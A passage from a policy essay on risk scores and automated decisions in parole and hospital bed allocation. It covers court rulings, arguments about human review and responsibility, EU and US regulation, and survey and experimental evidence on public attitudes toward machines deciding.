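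A Massachusetts prisoner got less from the courts than Loomis did. Jose Rodriguez was serving life for a rape he committed at 16, and the parole board had refused him for the fourth time. He argued, among other things, that the board had used an unsuitable risk tool, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, and had not properly explained its refusal. In *Rodriguez v. Massachusetts Parole Board* (2022), the state's Supreme Judicial Court said that both arguments fell outside its review. It could ask only whether the board had considered his youth at the time of the crime, and it found that the board had. It also held that a summary of reasons is enough under the parole statute and that the board had provided one, "if only barely".

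The court therefore never decided whether the tool was valid for someone imprisoned for a crime he committed as a teenager, or whether Rodriguez had a right to see how it worked. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, says in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Sidesteps Important Algorithmic Justice Issue* (2022) that the board had refused to explain why the tool rated him high-risk or to say whether anyone had tested its accuracy. EPIC also says the board based its refusals of parole on the tool. In the passages of its decision that the court quotes, the board stresses his history of sexual assaults and says only that it considered an assessment, so we can't tell how much the score mattered.

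The judges also repeated that Massachusetts prisoners have no federal due process rights when they apply for parole, because state law gives them no expectation of release. They left open whether the state constitution offers more protection. A Louisiana prisoner who demanded an explanation of his TIGER score would probably face the same obstacle, since even low-risk prisoners there have no right to release.

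In Massachusetts, a prisoner may be able to overturn a parole decision because nobody calculated a risk score, but another prisoner who has a score cannot find out whether it makes sense. *Massachusetts High Court Calls Denial of Prisoner’s Medical Parole without Risk Assessment* (Ankney, 2024) reports that in April 2023 the state's high court called a refusal of medical parole arbitrary because the state had made it without the standardised risk assessment that its regulations require.

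People who favour scores have a good answer to the complaint about secrecy, because a government can publish a simple formula in full. A man in Georgia can look up exactly how much a violent disciplinary charge added to his score, while no board member could explain her own judgement so exactly.

The reasons people give may also be rationalisations. Loomis's trial judge cited the COMPAS score at sentencing, then said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been exactly the same without it. Nobody can check whether that is true, and even the judge may not have been able to tell.

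Publishing a system's weights makes it easier to manipulate where people can influence the inputs. If hospitals knew that a slightly lower blood pressure reading would move a patient up the queue, some staff would enter the lowest reading of the day. The state could discourage this by checking entries against patients' charts. Parole scores based on old convictions don't have this problem, because prisoners can't change their past convictions.

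A published formula also explains only part of a decision. It can show a prisoner how his risk was calculated as 40%, but not why 40% is too high for release. In *Rodriguez* the court quoted Justice Thurgood Marshall's remark that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist", and said it would be better for the board to identify the facts it relies on and explain why they make the risk too great.

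### Being heard by a person

Full publication would not answer Susienka's main objection. She argues that even an AI system that always reached the same conclusions as human experts would wrong the people it judged, because someone has to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. By this she means that someone who understands what the outcome will do to this particular life must endorse it as their own judgement and tell the person affected. The philosopher Stephen Darwall used the term "recognition respect" for the respect we owe people simply because they are moral agents. On Susienka's account, software can't give this respect because it has no self-awareness or emotions and doesn't share human vulnerability.

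Susienka thinks the decision-maker also loses something, because a judge who has to look at the person she is sentencing is more likely to ask whether the law itself is right. Officials who only report a result may stop asking. Solove and Matsumi (2023) likewise argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations, and that the usual argument for machines, that people judge badly, leaves these out.

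This argument fits parole better than hospital beds. Susienka focuses on non-urgent decisions and on relationships like the one between a doctor and her own patient. The regulating doctors in Belo Horizonte have never met the patients they rank. If software did the ranking, the bedside doctor could still explain the result to the family, and might have more time to do so.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, challenges the idea that a human decision is more respectful. A hurried official may air a person's failings in front of strangers, or simply take a dislike to him, and a machine will do neither. If the person wants mercy, Huq adds, nobody has a right to that. What remains may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how we deal with the state. (Whether people really have this preference is a matter for surveys.)

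Huq's more practical argument is that human review can introduce errors as well as correct them. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and a conscientious employee found the mistake. But if everyone can appeal to a person, people with bad claims will appeal too, and reviewers will believe some of them. Huq cites studies in which probation officers made risk tools less accurate by overriding them. He also points to the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that judges had to follow until 2005. Once judges were free to depart from it, differences between them grew sharply, and some studies found that racial gaps grew too.

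Whether an appeal adds errors depends on how many of the original refusals were wrong. The table compares two invented systems that each refuse 1,000 people, all of whom appeal. In the housing system, 100 of the refusals are wrong. The parole system refuses people with a 40% risk of reoffending, so 600 of the 1,000 would not have reoffended. The careful reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals, but also 10% of the right ones.

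| | Housing: total errors | Parole: total errors |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 100 | 600 |
| Careful reviewer | 110 | 160 |
| Reviewer who tosses a coin | 500 | 500 |

Huq's warning holds for the housing system, where even a careful reviewer makes matters slightly worse. In the parole system, tossing a coin produces fewer errors than refusing everybody, if both kinds of error count equally. If releasing someone who reoffends is twice as bad as holding someone who would not, the coin does worse, scoring 700 against 600 for refusing everybody and 200 for the careful reviewer (lower is better). No real parole board is likely to be as good as the careful reviewer, but a much less accurate board could still improve on a rule that refuses everyone in a group most of whom would stay out of trouble.

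Huq would focus on improving the system, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes his point to be that people should get better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. Improving the system has a clear advantage over appeals, because the people who appeal tend to be those with money, education or help. Alexander could not have written his own appeal. But a right to calibration would not help him either, because he would still have no hearing even if TIGER were perfectly calibrated.

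### When a score counts as the decision

Many governments have endorsed some right to have a person review important automated decisions. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. Most of these endorsements appear in ethics guidelines, which a patient or prisoner usually cannot enforce.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people an enforceable right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign whatever the software produces. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a version of that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

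SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's ability to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also said that its customers made the decisions. Lenders generally don't have the formula, so OQ could not have got an explanation from them either.

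The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and according to Verfassungsblog (2023), this finding made the score a decision. A good score did not have to guarantee a loan for the scoring to count as a decision, just as a low TIGER rating does not guarantee parole. If this test applied in Louisiana, a TIGER rating would easily count as an automated decision.

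RisCanvi, Catalonia's prison tool, is a harder case. Staff rarely reject its risk levels, but the result of the SCHUFA test would depend on how often a high level leads to a refusal of leave or parole. The GDPR would not apply anyway, because it excludes carrying out criminal sentences. A separate EU directive covers that and similarly restricts automated decisions.

Hospitals come under the GDPR. If a European hospital used software to rank patients and doctors approved nearly every result, the ranking could legally count as the decision. Article 22 would not necessarily forbid this, because national law can authorise automated decisions if it provides safeguards. The CJEU said these must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. Using health data for such decisions requires either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves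 a substantial public interest.

These rights are worth little to someone with hours to live unless a doctor answers the phone immediately. Patients in Minas Gerais have weaker protection. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of a solely automated decision, but since 2019 it has not required a human to do the review.

### Someone who answers for the outcome

After Rebeca Molina died in Minas Gerais, her family blamed the score, and the state replied that doctors supervise the process. Philosophers have worried about such cases since 2004, when Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" created by machines that learn. Such a machine may behave in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control. Nobody is then held responsible for the harm, because it seems unfair to blame the makers or users and blaming the machine is pointless.

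Critics doubt that the responsibility gap exists. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that some harms are nobody's fault, and that the rest are the fault of the people who designed, built or regulated the machine. They think that if a machine is too dangerous to control, the fault lies in letting it operate at all.

The critics have the stronger argument about parole scores. A formula like Georgia's is predictable, since anyone with the weights can work out its result by hand. Louisiana's legislators and governor are clearly responsible for the rule, and the head of the corrections department is responsible for the choice of tool. But none of them has to look at Alexander's case, and the parole board members who would have looked at it are no longer allowed to.

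Molina's case involves more people, including hospital staff, software developers, health officials, regulating doctors and the hospitals that could have taken her. Each may have acted reasonably on the information available. Responsibility can be spread this way in any large hospital system, but using software adds its developers to the people who can say that someone else decided. No court appears to have ruled on who is responsible for her death.

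Susienka quotes a 2019 report by the legal scholar Karen Yeung for the Council of Europe, which warned that the people who supervise automated systems could become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures in systems they only partly control. A regulating doctor who had only a few minutes for each request and could not see the formula would be in roughly that position.

A government could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance to compensate people harmed by the system's errors, whoever caused them. A family would then have to prove that a wrong score or a missed update delayed the patient's bed, but not which programmer or doctor was at fault.

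Even that much proof requires records the family does not have, but a court can order a company to disclose them. In a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, patients allege that the company used AI to deny them care they needed after leaving hospital. The patients are on Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for the public health programme for older people. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the defendants to disclose the AI's error rates, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies*, an article by the law professor Diane Hoffmann.

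The patients put the error rate at 90% because nine out of ten appealed denials were reversed. That figure is alarming, but it covers only the denials that people appealed. If the company denied 1,000 claims and patients appealed ten and won nine, the reversal rate would be 90%, but nobody would have checked the other 990 denials. The patients with the strongest cases may also have been the most likely to appeal. To estimate the error rate for all denials, someone would have to review a random sample of those that nobody appealed.

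A single software fault can affect thousands of people in the same way, so a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a whole group, is a better way to challenge software than individual appeals. Hoffmann describes a successful class action against Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. The claims arose partly from the computer system that decided who was eligible.

The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent such failures before anyone has to sue. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that help judicial authorities interpret facts and apply the law. It also covers law-enforcement tools that assess the risk of reoffending, which probably includes tools that prisons use. Developers of high-risk systems must test them, document how they work and design them so that people can oversee them. These duties were to begin in August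 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2027.

The Act may not cover the simplest scores. It defines AI as software that infers how to produce its results, which may exclude a point table that doctors wrote by hand, such as SOFA. If so, a hospital could use SOFA to refuse someone a bed without meeting any of these duties, even though using a more accurate machine-learning model would trigger all of them.

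### Who sets the values

The Ontario and Pittsburgh pandemic plans used the same SOFA score but set different rules for who could have a bed. Choosing such a rule, like deciding how much risk justifies another year in prison, is a political decision even when a doctor or a programmer makes it.

Louisiana's legislators voted on their rule, but they let the corrections department choose the tool, which also let it decide who counts as low-risk. If the law had set a limit, such as a 30% risk of returning to prison within five years, voters could have argued about the number.

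One argument for leaving such details to experts is that statisticians need to refit a formula as conditions change, and a legislature may take years to correct a wrong number. Legislators could set the tolerable risk and the outcome to predict, and let statisticians choose the inputs and weights.

A majority can also choose badly. Susienka cites the philosopher John Harris, who pointed out that a preference does not become moral because millions of people share it. Courts can sometimes intervene, but only if they can see the rule. When antibody treatments for Covid-19 were scarce, some American states, including Utah and New York, prioritized patients partly by race or sex. Hoffmann notes that these formulas were simple and explicit, so people could challenge them under anti-discrimination law. Opponents might never have found the same preference if it had been hidden in a machine-learning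 model.

People can't argue about a system they don't know the government uses. A 2023 California law requires the state to report every year on automated systems that "assist or replace" human discretion in important decisions, including those about health care and criminal justice. For the first report, state agencies said they had none. According to CalMatters, the second report, in June 2026, listed six, including the prisons' COMPAS scores. The state's technology department said it found more because it had met with agencies and questioned them about their answers.

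One of the six checks unemployment claims for fraud. The state's employment department already had a fraud detection system in 2020, when it paused benefits for 600,000 Californians between Christmas and New Year. It is hard to understand the view that such a system did not affect important decisions.

California legislators also considered Senate Bill 1248, which would have banned state employees from using an automated system as the sole basis for a decision. It failed in the appropriations process in May 2026. The bill would probably still have let prison staff use COMPAS if they also considered other evidence. A similar ban in Louisiana would have conflicted directly with the TIGER rule.

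Hoffmann objects that American federal agencies assess how to reduce an AI system's risks without first asking whether they should use AI for that decision at all. She proposes that they begin with the interests at stake and the kind of judgement the decision requires, and seek public comment before using AI for high-stakes decisions. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that individuals should not have to find and challenge harmful systems themselves. The paper proposes, among other measures, approving each system for a stated use and reassessing it before a government repurposes it. Under such a rule, Louisiana would have had to reassess TIGER before using it to cancel hearings. The assessors might have asked why TIGER, which was built to assign prisoners to counselling, had no entry for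 whether the counselling had worked.

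## What surveys and experiments show about public attitudes

Few Americans would let AI decide a parole case or a patient's place in a queue by itself. More accept a machine that advises a person, and some people prefer the machine once they hear that it makes fewer mistakes. Huq, who would rather improve machine decisions than guarantee human ones, suspected that the wish for a human decision-maker is mostly a matter of taste.

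### Parole scores

In 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, Pew Research Center polled Americans in unusual detail about parole scores for *Attitudes toward algorithmic decision-making*. Respondents considered a program that compares people up for parole with others convicted of crimes and gives each a score that "helps decide" whether to release them. While 56% of respondents found its use unacceptable and 42% found it acceptable, they were more evenly split on fairness. About half thought the program would be fair to prisoners, though only one in ten thought it would be very fair, and 49% expected it to work.

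Among Black respondents, 61% thought the parole program would be unfair, compared with 49% of white and 38% of Hispanic respondents. But in the same poll, 45% of Black respondents said a personal finance score that businesses might use when offering loans would be fair, compared with 25% of white respondents. The answers on parole therefore probably have more to do with the justice system than with computer scoring.

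Pew also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Of those who found the parole score unacceptable, 26% said that every person or case is different, and 25% said that people can change or that the program might have poor information about them. Only 12% mentioned the lack of human involvement, and only 9% mentioned bias or profiling, although racial bias has dominated the expert debate about COMPAS. Their main complaints resembled those of Eric Loomis, who said his score was about other people, and Calvin Alexander, who could do nothing to improve his. A more accurate formula might satisfy people who worry about poor information, but it would do less for those who object to judging one person by the records of others, since every risk score does that.

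Some supporters thought the score would give prisoners a second chance, and others thought it would keep dangerous people locked up. About 13% of supporters accepted it only as one part of the decision. They made up roughly 5% of everyone in the poll, so a rule like Louisiana's, under which a moderate score alone decides the outcome, might have had 37% support instead of 42%. Support might have been even lower, because other supporters may also have taken "helps decide" to mean that a person would make the final decision.

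Public opinion looks more hostile in recent polls. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults about AI in hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. In each case, fewer than one in ten people would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and 45% to 54% wanted no AI involved at all. On parole, 26% would let AI assist.

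In the Rutgers survey, at most 36% would let AI decide parole alone or assist with the decision, compared with Pew's 42% eight years earlier. The two figures are hard to compare because Pew described a scoring program, while the Rutgers researchers asked about "AI", a term that many people in 2026 probably associate with chatbots. Someone who would accept a point sheet like Georgia's could easily object to "AI" in parole decisions. The Rutgers researchers also used an online panel instead of a random sample, although they weighted the answers to match the US population.

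The same surveys found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence hardly moved. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so people may partly have been rating whoever they thought was in charge of AI rather than the technology itself. Opinions of a parole score could likewise depend on which party's governor introduces it.

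### Screening sounds milder than deciding

People object much less to using AI early in a process than to letting it make the final decision. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* (2023), 71% opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision and 7% were in favour. Only 41% opposed letting AI review applications, and 28% were in favour.

But a program that reviews applications may reject most of them before anyone meets the applicants, which makes its review the final decision for the people it rejects. Pew's 2018 poll described such a program, which forwards only the résumés above a threshold score to a hiring manager. It was acceptable to 41%, almost the same share as for the parole score, which only helped someone else decide. The comparison is rough because losing a job interview is less serious than losing a chance of release, but it suggests that many people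 don't see letting a program screen people out as a much bigger step than letting it advise someone.

A pollster could therefore get quite different results for Louisiana's law depending on whether they asked if a score should "screen" parole applications or "refuse" parole, although both descriptions would be accurate.

### Health care

Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read medical scans if AI could read them more accurately than people. Of those surveyed, 81% chose AI with a human, 14% chose a human alone, and 3% chose AI alone.

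Adding a person might not improve the readings, because the person might overrule correct ones, as probation officers did in the studies Huq cites. People who chose the combination may have wanted someone to catch rare, absurd errors or to explain the result. Some may not have believed the AI would be more accurate.

Americans have become less comfortable with AI in medicine even as they use it more. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Yet 51% had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. People may accept advice from a chatbot because they can ignore it, while objecting to a system that sets their place in a queue for a bed.

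This decline fits a wider trend. According to Pew Research Center's *Views of AI's impact on society and human abilities* (2025), half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Many still wanted AI to play at least a small part in developing medical treatments. In June 2026, Pew found that 72% thought it extremely or very important for doctors and other providers to tell patients when they use AI in their care.

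A British survey on scarce organs found attitudes more favorable to AI. Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023), in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, asked 172 people to rate how acceptable AI would be in several areas of medicine, from 1 (perfectly acceptable) to 7 (totally unacceptable).

| Use of AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Medicine in general | 2.55 |
| Allocating medical resources | 2.99 |
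| Allocating livers | 3.26 |

In a small survey, 69.2% of respondents found the use of AI in liver allocation at least slightly acceptable. Even with a margin of error of about seven points, that is a clear majority. But 87.2% agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI, so the survey doesn't show support for letting software decide alone.

The wording probably also made the answers more positive, and the researchers accept that it may have. They asked about AI without offering a human alternative because they thought a direct comparison might unfairly turn people against it.

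They also asked whether people would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped allocate livers. About 73% said no and 10.5% said yes. If one potential donor in ten really withdrew, patients would die for lack of organs, and even a very accurate formula might not make up for the loss. But some of those who said yes may never have intended to donate.

When respondents divided 100 points among five qualities of a good decision-maker, they gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. These priorities should favour AI, since 82% expected it to be less biased than people and 89% expected it to be more consistent. But expecting consistency had no significant effect on whether people accepted AI. The strongest predictor was whether they thought it would dehumanise health care, as 61.6% did. People may dislike a system that seems to lack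 empathy even if they rank empathy below the other four qualities.

Dutch adults were more doubtful. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) reports a survey in which 3,915 members of a nationally representative panel rated three statements about more automated decision-making in health care, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 4.82 that it would be risky, 3.51 that it would be helpful, and 3.10 that it would be fairer.

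People who trusted doctors to tell AI-made content from human-made content tended to expect automated decisions to be fairer. This trust predicted these expectations more strongly than any other factor in the statistical model, but the effect was small. The model predicts that a one-standard-deviation increase in trust goes with a rise of about 0.17 points on the seven-point fairness scale. Familiarity with AI was a better predictor than trust in doctors of whether people expected such decisions to be helpful.

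Westerbeek and colleagues treat confidence in doctors' ability to recognise AI-made content as a sign of confidence in human oversight. This inference is weak, because a doctor may know that a priority score came from software and still be unable to change it. The survey answers are also older than the paper; de León, Wan and colleagues (2024) posted the data from this wave in May 2024.

### Nine experiments on moral decisions

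Polls can show how many people object to AI making these decisions, but people don't always know why they object. Psychologists try to identify the reasons by giving people versions of a story that differ in one detail and comparing their answers. Much of this work concerns algorithm aversion, a preference for a human decision-maker even when the machine does as well or better.

In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported nine studies with Americans and Canadians recruited on Mechanical Turk. In the first six, each participant read about a person or a machine making a decision and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it.

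| Study | Decision | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death choices in driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| 2 | Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| 3 | Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| 4 | Drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| 5 | Drone strike, successful or failed | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| 6 | The same surgery, but the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the parole study, the machine was CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. The human alternative was a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives. Participants also rated how well each could think, for example by planning ahead, and feel emotions such as guilt, fear and compassion. CompNet scored 2.73 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the committee scored above 3.6 for both.

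The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much of the 1.6-point gap in acceptability was associated with these ratings. About 0.8 points were associated with the machine's perceived weakness at thinking and about 0.2 with its perceived lack of feeling. The ratings did not account for the remaining 0.6. On these figures, people objected to a computer deciding parole more because they thought it was bad at thinking than because they thought it lacked feeling.

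That finding is less certain than the gap itself. Participants rated the machine's mind and its right to decide in the same sitting, so people who disliked the idea of it deciding may have rated its mind lower. The results also differed between studies. In the study of a failed surgery, the machine's perceived ability to feel mattered more than its perceived ability to think, while in the study of a successful one, only its perceived ability to think had a significant effect.

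The parole story also put the computer at a disadvantage, because participants read that parole depends on factors such as remorse, rehabilitation and the emotional testimony of victims, which few people would expect a computer to judge well. TIGER doesn't assess any of these. A story about predicting returns to prison from old records might have produced a smaller gap. Some participants may also have preferred the committee because it included community representatives, whatever they thought of computers.

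Studies 3 to 6 tested a simpler explanation, that people object because they expect machines to choose badly. Participants learned how the decision turned out, and the outcome was the same whether a person or a machine had decided. In Study 5, participants found both more acceptable when the decision succeeded, but the gap between them stayed about as large. The successful drone strike in that study still injured some civilians, so Study 6 used a case in which a child survived surgery and regained control of his body. People still preferred the doctor, by 0.7 points, less than half the gap for parole.

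In two of the stories, the researchers described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which seems to invite the answer they expected. When they repeated the drone study without that phrase, the gap shrank only slightly, from about 1.3 points to 1.1.

The last three studies tested ways to make the surgery machine more acceptable. The 100 participants in Study 7 chose who should decide whether to operate. Four chose the machine alone, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with advice from the machine. In Study 8, the machine spoke in an expressive voice and described itself as having emotions. Participants rated it as somewhat more able to feel, but no more entitled to decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that the machine made people uneasy.

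Study 9 gave the most useful result for polling. When the doctor and the machine each had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%. In a second version, each participant rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The higher success rate then made no significant difference. The machine with a 95% success rate received an average rating of 2.63, and a doctor with a 75% rate received 2.94.

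Many polls resemble the second version because they ask people to judge AI by itself instead of choosing between it and a person. A poll that gave the error rates of a parole board and a risk score, and asked people to choose between them, might find much more support for the score. The poll would have to give accurate error rates, though, and COMPAS's advantage over untrained volunteers was far smaller than 20 percentage points.

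### The dislike of maximising

Dietvorst and Bartels offer a different explanation in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They argue that people expect an algorithm to maximize one measurable outcome and ignore everything else. People accept this from a program that finds the fastest route home, but not when somebody's health or rights are at stake.

Their first study asked 707 people about decisions at a health insurance company. On a five-point scale, participants rated an algorithm an average of 0.83 points more likely than an employee to decide in this way. In the second study, another 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to hand one of seven decisions to an algorithm. The more a decision involved their sense of right and wrong, the more likely they were to say they would leave the insurer. Their intention to leave averaged 1.81 out of 5 when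 the algorithm chose which customers received advertisements, and 3.38 when it decided whether to cover a prescribed medicine.

The fourth study came closest to testing the cause. About 1,500 people who passed a comprehension check read that either a new employee or an algorithm would decide which medicines to cover. Some also read that the company would train the decision-maker to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes". The table shows how likely they were to switch insurers, from 1 (would not) to 5 (would).

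| | No special training | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

Training the employee to maximise closed about 70% of the gap between the employee and the ordinary algorithm. The same training made less difference for the algorithm, presumably because people already assumed it would maximise. Much of the hostility therefore seems to be towards maximising, whoever does it. Some is towards the algorithm itself, which people viewed less favourably than the employee even when both followed the same policy.

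This matters for intensive care because, under the Ontario and Pittsburgh plans, hospital staff were supposed to use scarce beds to save as many lives as possible. If Dietvorst and Bartels are right, some people would dislike that rule even if a doctor applied it without a computer. But insurers make money by refusing to pay for medicines, and participants weren't told which outcomes the company in the story wanted to maximise, so many may have assumed it was profit. A hospital that tried to maximise the number of survivors would probably meet less resistance.

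In two other studies, which did not involve an insurer, participants considered six decisions that each meant choosing between two groups of people, from handing out shop coupons to sending a rescue helicopter in a flood. They read that a person and an algorithm would be equally accurate, then stated a preference from 1 (only the person) to 7 (only the algorithm). For the decision with the most moral weight, the average was 3.1 in one study and 3.2 in the other. The midpoint is 4, so participants leaned slightly towards the human, though their answers varied widely.

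Researchers have not always found that a decision's moral weight explains people's aversion to machines making it. Dietvorst and Bartels describe earlier work in which people expected human decisions to be more ethical than machine decisions in five areas, with no significant difference between the areas. Bigman and Gray did not test whether people were less averse to machines making decisions with no moral content.

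### When people think the machine is fairer

Some surveys find that people expect AI to be fairer than officials. *Who is the fairest of them all?*, a survey of 958 Dutch adults, found that most respondents assumed automated AI systems were fairer than human decision-makers. Some said this was partly because the systems rely on data and calculation.

This seems to conflict with the later Dutch survey, in which the average person did not expect more automation to make health care fairer. But the surveys asked different questions. People who are asked whether AI is fairer than a person think about human favouritism, while those asked whether more automation will improve a health service may think about what they might lose, such as time with a doctor. The earlier survey also covered automated decisions more broadly, and people may trust doctors more than they trust other officials.

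Americans give similarly mixed answers. In the Pew poll on hiring, people leaned towards thinking that AI would be better than humans at treating all applicants the same, and that using it more would reduce racial bias. When YouGov (2026) asked about AI without comparing it to humans, only 32% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 23% to make ethical ones.

It is especially hard to determine how human prejudice affects these attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, describes American research from 2024 which found that people were generally averse to AI judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities were more approving. But in Pew's 2018 poll, Black respondents were the most likely to call a parole score unfair.

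Both results could be right. Someone who expects a judge to be prejudiced may prefer a machine to that judge and still think the machine unfair, because it learned from arrests made by prejudiced police. An 81-year-old man in the Pew poll argued for scores because he thought many Black men in prison would probably qualify for parole under more objective criteria. A pollster would need to ask about the score and the parole board together to find out how many people share this view.

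People can believe a machine is fair and still not want it to decide. Americans leaned towards thinking AI would treat job applicants more equally than humans would, but 71% opposed letting it choose whom to hire. A government that publishes evidence may therefore convince people that its software is impartial without winning their consent to its use.

People seem fairly evenly divided over whether humans or AI should allocate organs. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues cite an earlier study of kidney allocation that found such a split.

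### Blame

Thinking that a machine should not decide is different from blaming someone when it decides badly. In the insurance experiments, people threatened to leave the company for adopting an algorithm, although they were not told that it had made a mistake. Prisoners and most hospital patients cannot switch to a competitor, so they would have to express their anger through complaints, lawsuits or votes.

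In three of their studies, Bigman and Gray also asked how much compensation the family of someone killed in the story deserved. The effects were less clear than they had hoped, and they left the question of blame for later research.

It is therefore hard to say how the public would treat a parole board member who followed a low score and released someone who then committed murder. People might excuse her because she relied on an official tool, or blame her more for not thinking for herself. The Virginia judges who seem to have used low scores as political cover presumably expected to be excused. An experiment could test this by describing the same release and murder to every participant and changing only whether the official had followed or defied the score.

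### Which patients people would put first

Some people who object to a bed score may be objecting to its ranking rule rather than to the use of AI. The British liver survey separated the two objections by asking half its participants what a transplant committee should consider and the other half what an AI should consider. Both groups gave nearly the same answers.

| Most people would give priority for | Most people thought irrelevant |
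|---|---|
| Greater urgency | Past crime |
| Better chance of survival | Likely future crime |
| More years of life gained | Future contribution to society |
| Younger age | Social disadvantage |
| Better quality of life | Gender |
| Taking medication as prescribed in future | |
| Less drinking, past or future | |

These people evidently did not want a machine to follow different values from a doctor, which is some evidence against the idea that they feared a machine would maximise. Most of them wanted to reward, among other things, the chance of survival and the years of life gained, which a maximising rule would also count. Their preference for younger patients also fits poorly with Britain's liver score, which gives no credit for survival beyond five years.

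The respondents rated each factor separately, so they could support both urgency and survival without choosing between them. The list therefore doesn't show whether they think the next bed should go to the patient in greatest danger or to the one most likely to survive. The researchers say that how to weigh the factors against each other still needs study.

Most respondents would not move a patient up the list for being socially disadvantaged, but they could still accept correcting SOFA, which overestimates Black patients' risk of death. The correction would rank those patients by their real chance of survival, and most respondents support ranking patients that way.

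Past drinking is the most ambiguous item. Some people may want to penalise heavy drinkers for damaging their own livers, while others may see past drinking as a sign that the new liver will fail. A regulating doctor who wanted to apply these views to intensive care would need to know which reason people had in mind, because a pneumonia patient's drinking may have little to do with his chance of survival.

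There are other reasons the results may not apply to intensive care. Patients usually wait much longer for a liver than for an intensive care bed. Doctors also can't take back a transplanted liver, whereas the Ontario plan allowed them to reassign a bed if a patient didn't improve. People who accept ranking patients for a transplant may not accept taking someone off a ventilator.

### Who answers the questions

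Almost everyone in these studies was judging a situation they were not in. None of the surveys set out to sample prisoners or patients waiting for a bed, and both groups are hard to reach through an online panel. The research also includes few Brazilians. Brazil is not among the eight countries that Biały and colleagues list as the most studied, and 28% of the studies in their review concern the United States.

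Prisoners may not be more hostile to parole algorithms than the public is. A low score helped Andrew Hundley win parole in Louisiana, and a prisoner in his position might well prefer a formula to a harsh board. Someone with a moderate score like Alexander's has good reason to want a hearing. An average across all prisoners would hide this split, but a researcher could find it by recording each prisoner's score along with his opinion.

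Many respondents also know little about the systems they are judging. In the Rutgers survey, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, but respondents correctly judged only 48% of 12 statements about it. Daily users were far more confident but did hardly any better. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe the answers in their survey as fairly intuitive rather than considered.

More information might not produce agreement. In the Pew poll on hiring, 43% of those who had heard a lot about AI in hiring supported using it to review applications, compared with 21% of those who had heard nothing, though people who already like the technology may read more about it. In the Dutch health survey, those more familiar with AI expected automated decisions to be both more helpful and riskier.

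A survey for Louisiana could avoid some of these problems by describing a real case. Everyone would read about a 70-year-old man with a clean disciplinary record and a long history of drug convictions. One group would read that a computer score bars him from a parole hearing, another that a law bars anyone with that many convictions, and a third that a parole board heard his case and refused him. If the first two groups objected equally and the third objected less, people would mainly be objecting to the lack of a hearing rather than to the score, and replacing TIGER with a simpler rule would not satisfy them.

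## How the public and institutions reacted to real cases

People who answer surveys about AI are mostly judging imagined cases. In Minas Gerais, patients, doctors, mayors and prosecutors have been reacting since May 2026 to an actual platform used to move patients between hospitals. They have complained about it a great deal, but little of what they have said is about a machine making decisions.

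### The order to bring back the old platform

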